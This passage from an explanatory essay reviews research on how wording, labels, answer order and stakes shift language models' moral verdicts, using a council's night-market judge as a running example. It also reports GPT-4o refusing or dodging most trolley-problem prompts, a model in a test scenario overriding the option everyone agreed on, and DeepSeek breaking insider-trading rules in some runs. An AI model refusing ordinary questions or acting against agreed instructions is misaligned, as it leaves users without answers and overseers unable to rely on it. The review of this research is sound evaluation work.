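| Presentation edits without a cue | 1,852 | 1,254 | None intended |

Cues against the narrator mostly moved verdicts towards blame, as intended. Claiming that other people thought the narrator was wrong had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Cues in the narrator's favour produced more flips towards blame than away from it, but so did edits with no cue. Most of the original verdicts had cleared the narrator, which left more room for movement towards blame, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't show that favourable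 cues backfire in general. Self-justification did seem to backfire, raising the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator by 1.9 points.

A model could have good reason to respond this way. When Gemini added self-justification, it also deleted conflicting statements, such as "I felt bad for blowing up". The events were the same, but the narrator no longer expressed regret, and many people think regret matters when they assign blame.

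### Can a retelling be neutral?

A first-person account is testimony from someone with an interest in the verdict. Suppose a story says that someone borrowed a car with the owner's agreement. A careful reader might accept this as fact from a neutral narrator but be only 70 per cent sure of it if the borrower is telling the story. A reader who clears people only when at least 80 per cent sure of their innocence would then clear the borrower in the third-person version but not in the first-person one, without being inconsistent. First-person accounts can also reveal contempt or remorse. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that changing the viewpoint can subtly alter how intentional an act seems.

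This defence fits the results poorly. If the models distrusted interested narrators, they should have blamed them less once a neutral voice told the story. Instead, the presentation edits led to more blame, although the room verdicts had to move in that direction complicates the comparison. The defence also doesn't explain why so many verdicts flipped when the narrator was still telling the story. The new labels or the loss of the forum's conventions seem more likely causes, and neither is evidence about what the narrator did.

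Calling any rewording neutral also faces a more general objection. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the claim that a factor is morally irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory, though some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of theories. The weather on the day of an argument is probably one such factor, but the relationship between the people arguing is not. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o shorten posts from the same forum and turn conflicts with a romantic partner into conflicts with a friend, to avoid contradicting what their participants had told the chatbot. But someone who thinks partners owe each other more than friends do could reasonably judge the two versions differently.

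Researchers can avoid counting a change of tone as a change of verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) checks whether a model's replies to first- and third-person versions of a post assign fault for the act in the same way. If one reply opens with sympathy and the other with criticism, but both conclude that the act was wrong, the verdict is the same.

### Tone in a preference description

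A stakeholder judge answers a narrower question, so a neutral rewording is easier to define. The judge has to predict what the resident would say about the night market. Two descriptions of her are equivalent for this purpose if they give a reader the same information about what she wants and how much she wants it, regardless of their moral significance.

Tone can be part of that information. "I cannot take another summer of this" suggests a firmer objection than "The resident has concerns about noise", although both express a dislike of noise. A judge that rejects the market after reading her letter but accepts it after reading the summary may be responding correctly to a summary that understates her objection.

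The solution is to state the strength of the preference outright, for example "She would oppose any weekly event after ten, even one that created sixty jobs." Tone then adds little information about her preference, so a judge that still gives different verdicts for a calm and an angry version is reacting to style. If the tester can't ask the resident how strong her preference is, several people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts could read each version and rate how strongly she would object. Different verdicts on versions with the same rating would be evidence of prompt fragility.

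Tone is also an unreliable guide to how strongly people feel, because some write forcefully about everything and others understate what matters most to them. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise a related concern that outcomes may be unfair when they depend on how skilfully people present themselves. A judge that relies on tone could systematically underestimate how strongly polite residents object.

Persuasive cues also mean something different here than in the forum posts. "Everyone I talked to agrees with me" could be weak evidence that a forum narrator behaved well, but in the resident's letter it adds almost no information about her own preference, so it should rarely change the judge's verdict.

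### Changes that also move people

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied changes to moral dilemmas that should affect judgments, or at least do affect people's judgments. They began with short dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, then had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

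| Variation | What changes in the hostage dilemma | Number of variations in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 |
| Emotional | The hostages' screams and pleas can be heard on a recording | 138 |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 178 |

The dataset has 302 original dilemmas, and 108 of them have all three variations. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered every version 60 times, with ten repeats for each combination of three ways of asking the question and two orders of the actions. They measured sensitivity as the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action in the variation minus its probability in the original. Averaging over the 60 answers reduces the influence of random differences between repeats, the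 order of the actions and the way the question is asked.

To compare the models with people, they also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each person saw only one version of a dilemma. The model figures in the table are averages over the 108 dilemmas with all three variations.

| Variation | Average shift towards breaking the rule, models | Average shift, people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
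| Consequentialist | 10 points | 8 points (4 to 13) |
| Emotional | 6 points | 11 points (4 to 18) |
| Relational | 5 points | 12 points (5 to 19) |

Nearly all the models shifted in the same direction as people. Models that usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Enabling step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.1 changed its average shifts by less than 1.5 points.

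Sauter and Schirmer conclude that people respond most to relationships, while models respond most to consequences. But the human intervals overlap too much to establish an order, and the two columns cover different sets of dilemmas. Survey participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over consequences. If models do underweight family ties, a stakeholder judge might still predict that the woman who likes quiet will oppose the market after reading that her brother has a stall there.

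The paper also reports that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas without its judgments shifting on the same dilemmas as theirs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement on the originals, at 65 per cent, and its shifts correlated with the human shifts at 0.28 to 0.50. GPT-5.1 had 45 per cent agreement and correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. But only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift on a single dilemma has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that matched people's true shifts exactly would have a low correlation with such noisy measurements.

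When a dilemma contained an explicit order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations changed people's judgments a lot but barely changed the models'. A stakeholder judge might similarly treat "she always follows council rules" as final even when the real person would make an exception.

Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant edits as a control. This matters most for the consequentialist and emotional variations, which make the average dilemma 10 to 12 words longer. Any added sentence that draws attention to the victims could produce some of their effect. The relational variation changes only a few words, so length can't explain its effect. The consequentialist variation also sometimes adds a benefit, such as preventing the gang's further crimes, and a shift caused by that benefit is a response to the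 dilemma's content.

Developers may be able to adjust this sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer computed the average difference between Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for the varied and original dilemmas. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answered made the model more sensitive to the variations, and subtracting it made the model less sensitive. They did not compare these results with irrelevant edits, so it is unclear whether the adjustment changes the model's response only to moral content or also to added text.

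### How often people change their own verdicts

People aren't perfectly consistent either. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, then asked them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 49 per cent of the ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint (8 to 20 per cent, depending on the dilemma). A further 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint, so if "neither" counts as a verdict, about a quarter of verdicts changed.

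Few of these reversals seem to have been deliberate changes of mind. In a third round a week later, people who had reversed a judgment were more likely to reverse it again. Participants who said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable as judgments about life-and-death dilemmas, so the instability isn't limited to those dilemmas.

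Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested people more often and separated easy cases from hard ones. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs came up in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. The larger of two studies analysed 52 people, who departed from their own usual choice at most 1 per cent of the time on three easy pairs and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on three controversial ones. Two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair would disagree somewhat more often, but in at most about 24 per cent of cases.

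Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to factors such as years of life gained. The closer two patients were by a person's own weights, the less stable that person's choice tended to be. People also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main cause of the instability.

This limits how accurate a simulator can be. Suppose the resident, asked on many days about a market that closes at ten, would reject it 86 per cent of the time. A judge that always predicts "reject" would match her answer on a given day 86 per cent of the time, and no judge given only her usual preferences could do better. A description based on a single interview may also capture a passing mood. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session separately, models from two sessions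 with the same person made the same prediction for only about 80 per cent of possible choices. Some of that disagreement came from the small number of answers per session, since models fitted to the choices of a perfectly consistent rule matched 89 per cent of the time.

Human inconsistency doesn't justify random variation in the judge's verdicts, though. If the judge rejected the market in a random 86 per cent of runs, it would match the resident's answer only 0.86² + 0.14² = 76 per cent of the time. To represent her uncertainty, it should report an 86 per cent probability that she would reject the market. People hardly ever changed their choices on the easy kidney cases, so human inconsistency can't excuse a judge that often changes its verdict on easy proposals.

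Changes caused by wording are also harder to excuse than day-to-day changes. If residents' judgments vary independently, the variation largely cancels out in a large panel, but a bias shared by every simulated resident remains.

People are also sensitive to how a question is asked. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants and found that people could reverse their judgment of which of two actions was morally worse when asked in a different but equivalent way. A faithful simulator might therefore need to reproduce some framing effects. If the council's leaflet calls the market "a new source of local jobs", the resident will read those words and they may sway her, so the judge can reasonably take them into account. But she will never read the description of her that the council gives to the judge. Its wording can't affect her answer,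 so human framing effects don't justify a judge's sensitivity to it.

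## Moral questions asked in reversed form

The council can ask its judge "Would she approve of the night market?" or "Would she oppose it?" A consistent judge gives opposite answers to these questions. If it answers "no" to both, something besides the resident's preferences has probably influenced it, but one reversed question can't show what. The judge may tend to reject whatever a question proposes, produce the word "no" more readily than "yes", or choose the last option printed, which is often "no".

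As with the retold dilemmas, most of the models in these experiments gave their own verdicts rather than a stakeholder's, so the test designs are more likely than the effect sizes to apply to stakeholder judges.

### Changing the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and asked which was better. When Oh and Demberg relabelled the outcomes "(A)" and "(B)", the models' choices changed and often reversed. Swapping the labels between the two outcomes also changed the choices notably.

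Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's software had distributed features such as age unevenly between the labels. Suppose a tester writes 100 pairs of proposals and lists the quieter one as option A in 70 of them. A judge that always answers A, as some did in *JudgeSense*, would seem to prefer the quieter proposal 70 per cent of the time. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dataset, some models showed no significant preference on several of the features and chose more or less at random.

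The study used models that are now outdated, including a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, so its results are weak evidence of how often a current judge would change its answer. An unbalanced test set would still mislead a tester about any model that favours one label.

### Separating word and position

In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models tend to answer "no" in moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favored "no" even when the question was replaced with a logically equivalent one in which "yes" expressed the same judgment.

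*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates this bias into components using 20 dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing one person to save others. In each, one course of action serves the greater good and the other follows a moral rule. The study ran ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused to answer the other two.

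The basic test changes a single word, "approve" to "oppose", and also varies whether the prompt offers "yes or no" or "no or yes". Here is how it might look for the night market, with invented results:

| Question | Options as printed | Share of "yes" | Share that supports the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would she approve? | Yes or no | 10% | 10% |
| Would she approve? | No or yes | 20% | 20% |
| Would she oppose? | Yes or no | 40% | 60% |
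| Would she oppose? | No or yes | 70% | 30% |

Depending on the version, the tester would report that she supports the market with a probability of anything from 10 to 60 per cent. To find the causes, the tester calculates the judge's lean towards "yes" for each printed order:

d = P(yes | approve) + P(yes | oppose) − 1.

A judge that treats the two questions as opposites has d = 0, because its two "yes" rates add up to 1. In the example, d is 0.1 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.5 when "yes" comes first and 0.2 + 0.7 − 1 = −0.1 when "no" comes first. The average, −0.3, measures the judge's bias towards the word "no", regardless of its position. Half the difference, −0.2, measures its bias towards whichever option comes last. The two add up to the −0.5 that a tester would see with the usual "yes or no" order. Averaging the last column gives an estimate of 30 per cent support, in which both biases cancel.

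### Attachment to a verdict

The effect of "yes" could still come from either the word itself or the affirmative verdict it expresses. To separate the two, Huang had the models answer in letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. The prompts independently varied the question, the meaning of each letter and the printed order, giving eight versions. Across these versions, each letter means "yes" half the time and each verdict comes first half the time. If a model's share of affirmative answers still differs from half, neither the letters nor their positions can explain it. Huang calls this remaining bias "verdict attachment".

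| Configuration | Reversal effect with "yes or no" | Due to word | Due to position | Verdict attachment, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
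| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

All these effects are measured on a scale from −1 to 1. Sonnet 4.5's −0.91 means it answered "no" about 95 per cent of the time, whether the question was "Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?" Nearly all of this bias came from the word "no" and its position. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in the study, would pass the ordinary reversal test. But when it answered with letters, it affirmed 71 per cent of the questions, while a consistent model would be expected to affirm 50 per cent.

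Huang concludes that the yes-or-no test hides this attachment, but the attachment may instead arise only when the model has to translate its answer into a code. Both tests measure how often the model affirms the question, and Luna did so about half the time with "yes" and "no", so if the attachment was present there, a pull towards the word "no" must have cancelled it. Some of Huang's other results seem to fit the translation explanation better. When the labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned towards "I do", so it has no general aversion to affirmative wording. Sonnet 5's attachment was +0.26 with letters but −0.10 with plus and minus signs, while Luna's was at least +0.36 with letters, numbers, signs and Chinese words, so the choice of code mattered less for Luna.

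A council that replaces "yes" and "no" with letters to avoid one bias may introduce another. Opus 5 without reasoning, for example, had a pull of 0.32 towards the letter B. The council should therefore test the format it intends to use.

The measured bias also depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" endorsed the opposite action, Luna's attachment with letters fell from 0.42 to 0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. With numbers it fell from 0.38 to 0.07. In the yes-or-no version, however, a pull of 0.29 towards "no" appeared. A tester could likewise get different estimates of the same judge's bias by asking "Would she oppose the market?" and "Would she want the square kept free of markets?"

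### When "no" to both questions is consistent

A resident who doesn't care about the market neither approves of it nor opposes it, so "no" to both questions can be the right prediction. Such neutrality could in principle explain Sonnet 4.5's answers, but Huang argues against it on three grounds. First, the models nearly always took a side when they answered in their own words. Second, without reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini were both close to undecided on almost all the dilemmas, yet only Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards the word "no". Third, that lean mostly disappeared when letters replaced the words, whereas a neutral model should have kept choosing the letter that stood for "no". Sonnet 4.5's result with letters covers only 11 dilemmas because many of its answers were unreadable. Its result with numbers covers all 18, and the lean there was −0.13, far from −0.70.

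Someone testing a stakeholder judge can avoid the ambiguity by using a description that clearly implies support or opposition, or by offering "neither" as an answer.

### Why clear cases hide the bias

Format effects were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s)).

Here p is the probability of endorsing the greater-good option, θ is how strongly the model favours that option, m is the push from the format, and s is how gradually p changes as θ changes. The sign before m depends on which way the format pushes. Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. At θ = 0, the two formats give probabilities of 62 and 38 per cent, a difference of 24 points. At θ = 0.8, they give 99 and 97 per cent, because the model favours the option too strongly for the same push to change many answers.

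A test set made up of easy cases can therefore make a susceptible judge look robust. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no reversal effect, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning also had almost none, but 17 of the 18 were close calls for it, so its result is much better evidence of stability. For the night market, the informative cases are closing times near the latest the resident would tolerate.

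Huang also used the curve fitted to Haiku 4.5 to predict the model's average bias on ten new dilemmas. The predicted effect of the word was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49, while for position they were −0.37 and −0.32. The curve predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, so a tester can't use such a curve to correct single verdicts.

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest effects. Sonnet 4.5's reversal effect shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and Luna's verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. But GPT-5.4 mini's reversal effect rose from 0.01 to 0.11. Models also don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99 per cent of calls.

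### Ratings and free text

To learn what the models favoured without a yes-or-no question, Huang asked them to rate each course of action separately, for example from 0 ("totally unacceptable") to 10 ("totally acceptable"). The 24 versions of the prompt varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the action. The score θ is the greater-good option's average rating minus the alternative's, with ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Across equivalent versions, a dilemma's score had a typical spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a range from −1 to 1. The ratings also depended on format, but much less than the worst yes-or-no answers did.

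In another check, 21 of the configurations gave free-text answers about what they would do. Judge models from two different families read each of the 23,035 responses and recorded which option it chose, if any. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the responses that both scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the response had chosen an option, not which one it chose. Swapping the order of the options shown to the judge model changed none of 2,257 verdicts that recorded a choice.

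This agreement shows that the decisions were easy to read, not that a model would make the same decision given a different description of the dilemma. Better evidence is that the decisions matched the ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. The yes-or-no answers matched the ratings equally well once Huang averaged over both forms of the question. However, a correlation can't reveal a constant bias. If free text made every resident seem slightly more tolerant than ratings did, the correlation could still be perfect.

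To use this method, the council would ask the judge to write a sentence about what the resident would decide, then have another model record it as support, opposition or no clear verdict. In Huang's data, both transcribers recorded a clear verdict for 97.5 per cent of responses.

### Negation and conditions

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested more complicated reversals on 23 models. For each of 14 scenarios from areas such as medicine, business and war, the models had to agree or disagree with a decision phrased in four ways. Applied to the night market, the four would look like this:

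| Proposed decision | Answer that counts as endorsing late music |
|---|---|
| The council should allow music until midnight. | Agree |
| The council should not allow music until midnight. | Disagree |
| The council should create the jobs even if it has to allow music until midnight. | Agree |
| The council should not create the jobs if it has to allow music until midnight. | Disagree |

Elkins and Chun collected about 30 answers to each version and converted them into endorsement rates. Their Syntactic Variation Index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. It averaged 0.52, which they class as high fragility. Scores varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash scored zero in six of the seven subject areas, while the small OLMo 3 7B scored the maximum of 1 in all seven. A model that agrees with everything would also score 1, because its answers count as full endorsement of one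 version and full rejection of another.

The index can exaggerate inconsistency. With 30 answers per phrasing, a model that had a 50% chance of endorsing an action under all four phrasings would get an average index of about 0.19 from random variation alone. That is close to the 0.2 cutoff below which Elkins and Chun call a model robust. Random variation can't explain an average of 0.52, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

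The four versions also do not mean exactly the same thing. The resident might think late music is tolerable but that the council has no duty to allow it. She would then disagree with both "should" and "should not", and a judge that predicted this correctly would get the worst possible score. The conditional versions are explicitly about whether the jobs are worth the noise, while the plain versions leave her to weigh that herself. Some of the measured fragility may therefore reflect reasonable answers to different questions.

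Small open-source models were 2.2 times as fragile as the commercial ones. Elkins and Chun attribute the gap to investment in alignment rather than size. But the open-source models all had only about one to eight billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of alignment from that of size. A council that runs a small model on its own computers to keep residents' letters private should check negated questions with particular care.

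### "Should I" and "Is it permissible"

A refusal can also look like a moral position. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Their prompt mentioned the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and asked "Should I pull the lever?" In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tried this prompt and three variants on four OpenAI models, with 100 answers per variant.

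| Share of "yes", trolley problem | Original | "No or yes" | Full description of the scenario | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |

For the original question, 14 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs were "yes", 17 per cent were "no", and the remaining 69 per cent were refusals or gave no clear answer. Treating the low share of "yes" as opposition to pulling the lever would mistake these non-answers for a moral view.

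Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the request for advice in "Should I…?" That can't be the whole cause, because the refusals also stopped in a variant that changed only how the prompt introduced the problem, by describing the scenario in full. Apparently either this change or removing the request for advice was enough.

The apparent difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappeared for the lever version, but not entirely for the footbridge version, in which the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge. With a full description, o3-mini endorsed pushing 71 per cent of the time and o3 43 per cent, while GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o mini went from 0 per cent with the full description to 92 per cent when asked whether pushing is permissible. This may reflect a bias towards "yes", which the model showed elsewhere, but the answers don't strictly contradict each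 other, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should do.

Stakeholder questions have the same ambiguity. A resident may accept the night market, meaning she wouldn't object to it, without wanting the council to hold it. "Would she accept it?" and "Does she think the council should hold it?" can therefore have different correct answers, and a council should decide which question it wants answered.

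The date of a test can matter as much as its wording. GPT-4o's share of "yes" on the original prompt fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days, though the model version hadn't changed. Huang found that a measure of Claude Sonnet 4.6's order effect halved over seven weeks, while its reversal effect stayed at −0.273. If the council tests one wording in March and another in May, it can't tell the effect of the wording from a change in the service, so it should run both wordings in the same period.

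### How much is a scoring error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. A program that searches for "(B)" may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the option instead. Other programs compare the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers instead of checking what it writes, even if it would have phrased its answer differently.

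Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. They scored the answers with conventional methods where available, and also with a language model that checked whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. For Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 versions was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with the language model. The ranking of the models also became much more stable. On mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results. This suggests that the problem was rigid scoring, not the use of a program.

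But accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Human annotators checked responses to 300 of the questions under all 12 versions. For 27 per cent of these questions, the answer was correct under some versions and wrong under others. On the hardest science benchmark, the figure was 48 per cent.

The argument applies to stakeholder judges whenever software misreads their verdicts. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 2,400 yes-or-no answers that Huang's strict program could not read. In 2,399 of them, the only problem was a full stop inside the bold markers. Including these answers reduced the reversal effect from −0.18 to −0.13, so part of the apparent bias was a scoring error, but most of it remained. A tester who uses the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" should similarly check that the judge would have written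 one of those words.

Better scoring can't help when the judge reaches different verdicts. Hua and colleagues' benchmarks all have known correct answers, so a scorer can recognise two differently worded responses as the same answer. But if a stakeholder judge writes "She would accept the market" under one format and "She would reject it" under another, even a perfect scorer will record one acceptance and one rejection. When the council counts these labels, the format has changed its result, whatever the model might have said in a longer answer. Free text is a remedy only if the council also uses it in practice, because testing the judge with free text and then deploying it with "yes or no" would leave the deployed version untested.

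## Dilemmas with rising stakes and added reasons

Suppose the council moves the night market's closing time from 9 p.m. to 1 a.m. in one-hour steps. With each step, a good judge should find the resident above the square less willing to accept the closing time, however her description is worded. Two studies from 2026 tested models in roughly this way, varying the presentation of moral dilemmas and either the stakes or the reasons for acting.

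As in the earlier dilemmas, the models gave their own judgments, so the results can't show how accurate a stakeholder judge is. They show how models respond to content when the wording also varies. They are most relevant to a stakeholder judge whose description doesn't say how to resolve the deciding trade-off, because the model still has to resolve it.

### Three jobs, five levels of stakes

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine models three simulated jobs, each ending in a single decision.

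| Scenario | The conflict | Lowest stakes | Highest stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | The agent could stop a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review | A contained breach | Poison reaches a wildlife reserve and a school |
| Smart-home upgrade | The agent should recommend suitable upgrades, but the customer is elderly, confused and short of money | A negligible fee | Half the customer's monthly pension |
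| Data policy | A customer wants a direct answer about data, but the agent's instructions favour a link to the policy | Name and email address | Financial and medical records |

They wrote each scenario in five wordings, combined these with five levels of stakes, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times. Both options were defensible, so they didn't score the model's choice. They also ran another 50 versions of each scenario, 20 times each, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. For example, a manager gave the agent permission to stop the leak.

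Libert and colleagues used the results to test four conditions they consider necessary for a coherent policy, meaning a mapping from situations to verdicts in which the verdict changes only when something relevant does.

| Condition | What it requires | Score of a judge that always accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording does not change how often the model acts | 1 |
| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, that rate moves in one direction or stays flat | 1 |
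| Decisiveness | At any one level of stakes, the model nearly always gives the same verdict | 1 |
| Pareto viability | The model picks the option that everyone favours | 0 |

A constant judge passes the first three conditions and fails only the last, Pareto viability. Pareto viability is 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices in the versions with agreement. The agreed option is to act in half of those versions and not to act in the other half, so a constant judge gets half right and scores zero. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four scores, so it is also zero.

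For stability, let p̂ⱼₖ be the share of runs in which the model acts at stakes level j under wording k, and let p̄ⱼ be the average over the five wordings. The variance across wordings is

sⱼ² = ¼ Σ (p̂ⱼₖ − p̄ⱼ)².

Some of this variance arises only because each version ran 100 times, so Libert and colleagues subtract p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)/100 and replace negative results with zero. If vⱼ is what remains, then

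S = 1 − √(average of vⱼ / 0.30),

where 0.30 is the largest variance that five wordings can produce. If the rates typically differ by a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, S is 0.91. With 20 points, it is 0.63.

Monotonicity compares the total movement in the average rates, T, with the distance between the first and last levels, N:

T = Σ |p̄ⱼ₊₁ − p̄ⱼ|, N = |p̄₅ − p̄₁|, M = N / (T − E).

E is how much T would exceed N by chance if the true rate were the same at every level. M is set to 1 if T − N is no larger than E or is below a very small minimum.

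Suppose the judge accepts a market that closes at nine in 90 per cent of runs, then 60, 80, 40 and 20 per cent as the closing time moves hour by hour to one in the morning. The steps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so T is 1.1, while N is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With 500 runs at each closing time, E is about 0.07, and M = 0.7/(1.1 − 0.07) = 0.68. The rise at eleven o'clock lowers the score; if the judge had accepted the ten o'clock closing in 85 per cent of runs, the rates would have fallen at every step and M would be 1.

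The formula ignores direction, so a judge that rated the resident as happier with each extra hour of music would also score 1. Libert and colleagues needed this because rising stakes favour acting in one scenario and not acting in another. A tester who knows that the resident values quiet should also require the rate to fall.

### A steady trend with large wording effects

Monotonicity was below 0.9 in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario. Some of those low scores may be noise, because a model acting at random would exceed the allowance E roughly half the time. Models whose verdicts barely changed with the stakes account for some of the high scores. But some responses to the stakes were strong and sensible. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the smart-home upgrade 96 per cent of the time when the fee was negligible and 2 per cent when it took half the pension.

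Yet rewording alone changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points at a single level of stakes. Both results are possible because M uses rates averaged over the wordings. Here is an invented example with two wordings of the resident's description:

| Share of "accept" | 9 pm | 10 pm | 11 pm | Midnight | 1 am |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | 40% |
| Wording B | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
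| Average | 80% | 60% | 49.5% | 35% | 20% |

The average falls at every step, so M is 1, but the two wordings differ by 99 points at eleven o'clock. The latest closing time the judge tolerates is more than three hours later under wording A than under the other wording. The council could trust this judge's preference for earlier closing times, but not her answer on whether eleven o'clock is acceptable. An average can also fall steadily while the rates under a single wording rise and fall, so a tester should calculate M for each wording separately.

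The 99-point difference is the largest gap between the highest and lowest action rates under five wordings, across nine models, three scenarios and five levels. Chance can't explain it. If a model acted half the time under every wording, the largest of its 15 gaps would typically be about 20 points. The largest gap was 46 points for Mistral Large and more than 50 for each of the other eight models. Full rewrites may also change the emphasis, for instance by making an instruction sound firmer, so some of the variation could be a response to meaning.

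The study's three scenarios are too few to show how common such gaps are. Scores also varied greatly between scenarios. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 overall on the chemical leak and 0.36 on the data policy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 and 0.21. A council therefore can't assume that a judge stable on playgrounds will be stable on night markets.

Many of the low scores on the data policy were for decisiveness, which is one minus four times the average of p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ). Six of the nine models scored below 0.20 on this measure. Libert and colleagues interpret this to mean that the same prompt produced opposite verdicts about half the time, but firm verdicts that differed between wordings would also bring p̄ⱼ near 50 per cent. The stability score helps separate the two causes. Llama's scores of 0.59 for stability and 0.15 for decisiveness imply that wording accounted for about a fifth of the variation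 in its verdicts, and random differences between identical runs for the rest.

Agreement among everyone involved didn't always determine the model's choice. On the data policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Pareto viability of 0.43, meaning it chose the agreed option about 72 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it chose to answer the customer directly, even though the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. The versions in which everyone agrees are the closest in the study to a clear preference description. A similar test could check whether a stakeholder judge still accepts the market when the resident explicitly says that she wants it, even if the model would usually predict that she doesn't.

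Changing the temperature can change a judge's verdicts as well as how much they vary. In an earlier insider-trading scenario, Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at temperature zero and 53.3 per cent at a temperature of 0.6. A tester who lowers the temperature to reduce variation between repeated runs may therefore get different verdicts from those the council will get. Three other models never broke the rules under any rewording of that scenario. They may have had a firm policy against insider trading, or they may have recognised a published test. Libert and colleagues wrote new scenarios for the main study because of the second possibility.

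### Is there a policy beneath the wording?

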